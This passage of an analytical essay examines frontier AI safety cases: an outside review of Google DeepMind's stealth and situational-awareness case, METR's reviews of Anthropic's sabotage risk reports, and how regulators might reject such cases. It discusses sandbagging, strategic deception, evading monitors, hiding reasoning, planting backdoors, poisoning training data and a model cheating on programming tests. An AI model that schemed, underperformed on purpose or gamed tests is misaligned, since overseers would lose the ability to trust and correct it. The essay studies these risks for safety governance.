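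The eleven awareness tests also provide less evidence than eleven independent tests would, because nine of them require the model to notice the same thing, that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers count roughly three distinct tests, one for those nine and one for each of the others. Suppose a model with basic awareness had an even chance of failing any one test (again, an invented figure). It would fail all eleven about once in 2,000 times if they were independent, but it would fail three independent tests once in eight.

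The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests informative. In one, the model has to conceal what it has done, and in the other, it has to get past an automatic monitor. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on both. The other three tests depend heavily on other skills, such as planning or persuasion. In the decision sabotage test, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 per cent of the time. The reviewers treat this as weak evidence against Google DeepMind's claim, and elsewhere in their report they note that the result may be due more to persuasiveness or hurried participants than to stealth.

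These ratings are two people's judgements, and the method doesn't define where "weak" ends and "moderate" begins. The raters found the exercise useful because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but they said the results were "not directly useful". The reasoning behind the ratings is more persuasive, particularly the point about the nine similar tests, which anyone can check.

### The three counter-cases

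The reviewers wrote three counter-cases, each aimed at something on which the argument depends:

- The test results cannot support the claim that the model lacks the two abilities.
- Google DeepMind has not shown that human oversight would work.
- Tests of a model are not enough without evidence about the company that builds and runs it.

The counter-case about tests includes six objections, any of which the reviewers think could be enough by itself. Some repeat the points about coverage. Another is that the model might be sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, which would take some of the awareness that the tests are supposed to detect. A low score could therefore come from a model with too little ability or from one with enough to hide it. The reviewers see a gap in the case because it doesn't prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not sandbagging. Such proof would be hard to provide, and Shah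 and Farquhar (2026), writing for Google DeepMind's AGI safety team in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, say that alignment tests robust to a deceptive model would be hugely important but seem very intractable. A developer could still offer partial evidence, such as gradual changes in score from one model to the next or signs from the model's internal workings.

The reviewers also object that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which testing alone cannot establish. They do not say whether they mean per hour, as in aviation, or per year, which would be nearly 9,000 times stricter. The objection holds either way, because sixteen kinds of test could not establish either figure.

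In their counter-case about oversight, the reviewers first object that Google DeepMind does not say who reviews the model's work, how quickly they could intervene, or who has the authority to shut the model down. The reviewers also doubt that overseeing a model resembles overseeing an employee. Many copies of one model may make the same mistake at once, and people who approve a long run of good work tend to stop checking it carefully. If the model also helps write the software that monitors it, the monitoring is no longer independent.

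The third counter-case resembles the York team's demand for a record of how developers build their models. Barrett and colleagues want evidence that the company controls changes to a model after testing it, protects the tests from interference, gives somebody the authority to stop a release, and employs competent safety staff. The last point has some support in Google DeepMind's own remarks, quoted in the review, that the human scores "should be taken with a pinch of salt" and that its thresholds are "somewhat arbitrary". Admitting these weaknesses is better than hiding them, but a company that relied on the case for a release would have had reason to collect better scores first.

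None of the three is a full counter-case, because the reviewers argue that the top-level claim is unproven, not that it is false. Nothing in the review suggests that Gemini 2.5 Pro is unsafe to use inside Google. The review is therefore a limited trial of counter-cases and could not show whether the method helps to tell a dangerous system from one whose safety is badly argued. The reviewers drew detailed diagrams for two of the three but left them out of the report for length, so readers cannot check how those arguments fit together.

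### A deployment decision or a research paper?

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard they would apply to a decision to deploy a model. If it was a research paper, some of their criticism is too severe, because a paper that introduces a set of tests does not need a hazard log or a named person to accept the residual risk. Other criticisms apply whatever the paper's purpose. The premise about human oversight has little support, and the nine tests are similar to one another.

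Barrett and colleagues call the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying a frontier model. They praise the tests and say that the case's gaps "reflect the current state of the field". They worried that harsh criticism would discourage other companies from publishing. The number of faults found here is a poor guide to how Google DeepMind compares with its competitors, because a developer that releases a model with only a table of scores gives outsiders far less to criticise.

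The reviewers also conclude that Assurance 2.0 enabled them to find the problems, but the evidence for this is thin. One of the method's inventors was on the team, there was no second team using a different method, and the reviewers had noticed many of the problems before the structured work began. By then they had spent a week studying the method, which may have helped them notice the problems. Some of them had never worked on safety cases before, which makes it more impressive that they found so much, but they may have missed things that experienced assessors would have seen.

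The timing shows how hard it is for outsiders to keep up. Phuong and colleagues expected their case to hold for four months, until about September 2025. The review is dated 27 April 2026, after Google DeepMind had released Gemini 3 Pro. Even if the reviewers had started the day the case appeared, their three months of work would have taken up most of the period it was meant to cover. They acknowledge that developers will want something faster but leave open how to provide it. METR had closer contact with the developer when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

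Most of the delay that developers could prevent comes from missing information. Barrett and colleagues ask developers to state what decision a safety case supports, which system and users it covers, which parts they consider weakest, and what change would make it invalid. They also want trusted reviewers to be able to run the tests themselves or at least see records of them. If some details must stay secret, the company should say so and explain what part they play in the argument. Barrett and colleagues suggest naming the company, not individual employees, as the author of a safety case, because the company is responsible for the release and because people find it hard to hear their own work criticised.

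None of this gives reviewers any power. Google DeepMind did not have to answer the review, change the case or delay a model.

### Later assessments at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind does not appear to have replied publicly to the review. Shah and Farquhar describe the stealth and awareness tests in their July 2026 summary but do not mention the review. However, the company has used the argument again and changed the rules around it.

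In November 2025, five months before the review came out, Google DeepMind repeated the main premise in its report on Gemini 3 Pro and ran the same tests on an earlier version of that model. The earlier version solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges (the company counts five elsewhere in the report). The company concluded that the model had not reached its threshold for misalignment. It described the approach as exploratory and gave no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

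Whatever the original safety case was for, Google DeepMind later used its conclusion to judge the danger of a model it was releasing. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". The company replied that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. This reply relied on the broad kind of conclusion, and the reviewers later rated the evidence for that kind of conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro as weak.

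The company also had evidence from outside testers, who examined whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research. They found that it was better at this than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage. They thought it unlikely that the model could cause a catastrophe this way on its own during internal use. This evidence is more direct than the configuration-file tests, though it covers only one of the three kinds of sabotage.

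Ten days before the date of the review, Google DeepMind published a new version of its rules, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). It adds "tracked" capability levels, for risks that are significant but less than severe, to the existing "critical" levels. The threshold for stealth and situational awareness is now a tracked level, although it is defined almost the same way as the lower of the two exploratory critical levels in the Gemini 3 Pro report. When a model reaches this level, the company will periodically assess the remaining risk, taking account of high-risk uses inside the company.

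The new rules address part of what the reviewers asked for, though they cannot be a response to the published report. The earlier thresholds had no criteria for accepting risk. Now someone in the company's governance structure must judge the residual risk acceptable before an external release or a high-risk internal one. But the company requires a safety case only when a model reaches a critical level, and the remaining critical levels in this area concern how far a model can speed up or automate AI research. So a model could cross the stealth and awareness threshold without Google DeepMind having to write a safety case of the kind the reviewers examined.

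Shah and Farquhar also describe work on two matters the reviewers raised. The company now monitors the AI agents its own staff use, which could eventually supply the missing evidence about oversight. It has also built tests of whether a model would attempt sabotage when given the chance, using real situations from deployment so that the model is less likely to recognise a test. These tests measure the model's inclination to scheme, which the reviewers noted on first reading was missing from the safety case. Shah and Farquhar think such tests may catch early scheming models but are unlikely to catch very competent ones.

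## Whether anyone can refuse a frontier AI safety case

Safety engineers' third complaint is that no frontier AI developer has had to submit a safety case to an outside body that could reject it and so keep the model out of use. Google DeepMind, for example, could ignore the outside review of its safety case because the reviewers had no authority over the company. Some outsiders have read such documents closely, with access to confidential material, but the engineers object that developers can proceed even if these readers are not convinced.

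### An oil platform waits for acceptance

Under Britain's offshore safety case regulations of 2015, a company that wants to produce oil from a new platform in the British North Sea first sends the regulator a description of the design, early enough to take account of the regulator's comments. Months before production starts, the company submits a full safety case. Specialists in subjects such as fire, structures and wells then examine the argument.

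The company claims, among other things, that the crew could survive a gas fire for an hour in a protected refuge. An inspector asks whether the ventilation would draw in smoke. The company can test the ventilation, fit dampers that close when they detect smoke, or show that smoke could not reach the intake. Until the regulator accepts the safety case, the platform earns nothing, and operating it would be a criminal offence. Most disputes presumably end with a better answer or a changed platform, so the regulator seldom has to refuse outright.

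After acceptance, the company must follow the arrangements described in the case, review it at least every five years, and obtain acceptance again before making a major change.

The company chooses its own arguments, as Wilkinson noted in his reply to Leveson, so the inspector doesn't have to design the ventilation or prove that it is dangerous. The inspector only has to find the argument unconvincing, and the company then has a strong financial reason to resolve the doubt. The platform also stays idle while the inspector is undecided. This power is useless if nobody reads the case, as happened with the Nimrod.

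### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Among outsiders, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has come closest to this kind of examination. In 2025, Anthropic reported on the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would commit sabotage that contributed to a later catastrophe. The company argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex ones, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It then considered nine routes to catastrophe, such as planting back doors in code or poisoning the training data of later models, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

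The online post *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* called Anthropic's report the first time a developer had made "something like a safety case" for a model. Google DeepMind had made a case a few months earlier, but the description is otherwise fair, since the report has a main claim, supporting claims and evidence. It is also the kind of risk report Greenblatt prefers.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes unusually good access. Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review and sample data from its tests, and answered a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers, to check whether the company had misrepresented anything. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and found no substantial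 inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute had increased for the newer models.

The checklist led to one important correction. Developers can look for signs of bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If training penalises the model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave such signs out. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An earlier draft of METR's review had listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so the drop slightly understates how many were corrected.

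METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. The review took about ten weeks and began when the public was already using both models.

The next review followed a similar pattern. Anthropic announced its report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, and the official review began the next day, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent a draft two weeks later. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) released reviews of both versions on 12 March and promised another if later changes to the report materially affected its opinion.

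METR again agreed with the main conclusion but had two major objections: Opus 4.6 might have recognised the alignment tests, and Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do on its own. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from those tests. It had also seen Opus 4.6 cheat in more than 10 per cent of runs on one set of long programming tasks. METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, but a regulator deciding before release would not have had that evidence.

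### A case that did not support its conclusion

A third review came closest to a refusal. In April 2026, METR examined the part of another Anthropic report that dealt with models automating research and development. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, and that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field was therefore very low. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, because most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for the model.

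The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer available was that this was unlikely, meaning a chance below 50 per cent. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 per cent would all have chosen that answer, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the chance was very low.

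At first, three employees said the model was likely to reach this level, and two thought it already could. Anthropic followed up only with these five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the employees hard, but it had read only summaries of the conversations. The follow-up fits Leveson's account of confirmation bias, since the company rechecked only the answers that counted against its claim.

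METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. METR nevertheless agrees with the conclusion, because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field. Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed and asked Anthropic for much more information.

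An inspector in a safety case regime would have had to treat the two findings differently. The developer bears the burden of proof, so an inadequate argument is grounds for sending the case back even if the inspector suspects the system is safe. METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey, and Opus 4.6 stayed in use. That may well have been the right result for this model, but it left untested what happens when an outsider finds an argument inadequate and the developer wants to go ahead.

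Anthropic could also veto publication of either 2026 review. It did not use the veto, and its check for confidential material led METR only to reword one minor point in the March review. METR wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The previous policy had committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It had also required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. Anthropic (2026) conceded that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed the threshold, and had promised sabotage reports for more capable models partly for that reason.

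Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In it, the company must explain the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify it. The report is close to a safety case, but Anthropic need not show that the risk is acceptable by a fixed standard. The reports also aren't tied to each release, although Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

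The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. The policy requires a full external review only if a report both covers a model that can automate AI research to a specified degree and omits information that a researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes eventually to have their comments before the board considers the report.

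The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that chooses some of its directors, comes closest to having the power to refuse a safety case. The trust can demand an external review and must approve the choice of reviewers. If Anthropic's reason for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already create, both the board and the trust must approve the report, so either could refuse. But the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, and otherwise it is only told of the decision.

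Anthropic's stated reason for keeping the decision is that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. It therefore recommends more for the whole industry than it promises to do alone. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely, and that outside bodies ideally determine which arguments are adequate. On this last point, it agrees with the safety engineers. But it has promised to meet such a standard alone only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

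*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by a lead author of the change, says the old policy could easily give the impression that it bound Anthropic to pause unilaterally. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomes the company's honesty about what it will do. It also warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and that the new reports still rely largely on Anthropic's account of itself.

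### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools, roughly what its own risk assessors have. Anthropic can no longer veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

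This is a clear improvement on the earlier reviews. An evaluator working inside the company does not have to wait for it to choose which documents to send, and can notice problems that are missing from the reports. METR is so far the only organisation with this access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but still needs the company's approval to publish.

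Even METR still cannot see some information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic in a checklist to confirm that the model did no hidden reasoning beyond the text that people could read. If METR cannot see the architecture, it may have to take the company's word for this.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the access METR gets, but a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change its conduct. METR can publish a warning, which might alarm customers, employees and lawmakers, but Anthropic can still release the model. Anthropic also chose its evaluator, which experts see as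 a threat to independence, according to Reuters.

### What the law allows

The European Union has the strongest power over frontier models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a developer does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

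The act does not use the term "safety case", but developers that sign the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to produce something similar. For each model that poses a systemic risk, they must send the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. They also agree to use independent external evaluators, with some exceptions. A developer can decline to sign, but must then show in another way that it meets the act's requirements.

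The complaint therefore needs qualifying, because the European Commission, through its AI Office, can now read a developer's safety argument and act to remove the model from the European market. But the developer does not have to wait for the argument to be accepted. If the AI Office is slow, understaffed or undecided, the model stays on sale, whereas an oil platform would stay idle until the regulator accepted its safety case. The Commission has to build a case for intervening, which shifts much of the burden of proof from the developer to the regulator, and the model may be withdrawn too late to prevent harm.

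American laws mostly require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar. Neither law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, even if its published argument is weak.

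OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May that explains how its practices fit the Californian act and the EU's code. It describes the company's procedures for all the models those rules cover, so it isn't a safety case for any one of them.

Illinois has gone further with a law on audits. An audit can establish whether a company kept its promises, but a company can comply fully with a weak framework. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its policy, under which it commissions a yearly outside review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary, so a company could disregard its auditor without breaking the law.

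In September 2026, OpenAI asked for a stricter rule than these, saying that developers should have to produce a safety case before frontier training runs continue. This is a proposal for regulation and doesn't include a model or safety argument that anyone could review. It would move the decision earlier than release, which makes sense if a model can do harm during training or internal use. The effect would depend on who judged the safety case, because the rule would add little to the decisions company executives already make if developers judged their own.

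### Who would examine the cases?

Leveson (2014) doubts that regulators can do this work at all. In *NYTimes*, a message to a mailing list of system-safety engineers, she points out that a company may use any argument or method of analysis it likes, and that nobody can be an expert on all of them. She says she could not do the job well herself, and asks whether the people who could would work for a government salary.

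Leveson describes a European regulator who told her that systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to understand, so they accepted the companies' calculations of probability. She asked how they could tell whether the calculations were even reasonable if they didn't understand the designs, and he had no answer. The problem would be worse for a language model, whose own developers do not understand how it works. But a regulator that could refuse a safety case would not have to accept a calculation it could not check, and could instead ask for a simpler system or for outside safeguards that its staff understood.

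Leveson also thinks safety cases need too many examiners. By her figures, Norway had about 100 officials, all with a master's degree or the equivalent, checking 105 offshore installations. Britain had about as many inspectors as rigs. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or about one for every 58.

Staff numbers are a smaller obstacle for frontier AI, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Small teams at METR reviewed Anthropic's reports within weeks. People who understand both the models and the ways a test can mislead are scarce. Developers compete to hire them, and a regulator would have to do the same. Wilkinson suggests that status and pay matter here, since he thought offshore regulators in Britain and Australia had more of both than their American counterparts.

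A government can also build expertise. In the same discussion, Martyn Thomas, a director of Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory, said that the country's safety regulator has its own research establishment, which reproduces major explosions and tests tankers to destruction. AISI does comparable research on AI models, but Britain has no frontier AI regulator that could use its findings to refuse a safety case.

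Leveson prefers prescriptive rules based on past accidents, but frontier AI has no long record of accidents to base them on. Wilkinson also argued that rule-makers could never have kept up with offshore technology, which changed much more slowly than AI does.

One of her warnings does apply, which is that in her experience some American companies promoted safety cases because they hoped to escape strict procedures and write whatever they liked. AI developers have few such procedures to escape, but they could still offer voluntary safety cases as a reason for governments not to regulate. Without a body that can reject a safety case, lawmakers would find it hard to tell whether the offer was worth anything.

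### Is it too early?

A regulator that approved safety cases now might also preserve poor methods. Developers would copy the first accepted case, and the regulator would find it awkward to reject an argument it had accepted a year earlier. Anthropic's reports show how quickly an argument can become outdated. In 2025, the company's first main claim was that Opus 4 was unreliable at tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. By February 2026, it no longer used this as a main claim and relied instead on limits to the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning.

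This objection is strong against fixed tests or a compulsory template, but weaker against the offshore model, in which the company chooses the argument and must revise it when the system changes. A regulator could also make each acceptance expire after a short period, such as six months. It would then need enough staff to examine the same companies repeatedly, so the problem of expertise would return.

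Reviewers may also learn more from voluntary review for now. Anthropic investigated its own training after METR's question and reported a fact that weakened its case. A company might be slower to volunteer such a fact to an official who could stop a release, and might send lawyers to the meeting instead of researchers. But a regulator can compel answers, while a voluntary reviewer depends on the company's goodwill for access. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic's cooperation with METR is also weak evidence of how less willing companies, which have not invited any reviewers, would behave.

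Greenblatt doubts that companies will manage to write high-assurance safety cases in time. If he is right, a regulator that demanded high assurance would have to refuse every very powerful system. It would come under heavy pressure to lower the standard, and might end up giving weak arguments official approval.

Greenblatt also doubts that companies would stop voluntarily, which is a reason to give a regulator the decision. Anthropic's argument about competition is another. A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, but a rule that binds all of them removes much of that disadvantage, at least within one country. The rule wouldn't bind foreign developers, so Anthropic wants governments to harmonise their standards of evidence.

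Nonbinding reviews would be an easy way to learn how a binding review might work before any government creates one. METR could examine a risk report before a model's release and state publicly whether it would have accepted the argument, while the company still decided whether to release the model. After several models, people could compare these verdicts with what happened once the models were in use, and see how often a reviewer would have refused, how long each refusal would have lasted, and whether the missing evidence turned out to matter.
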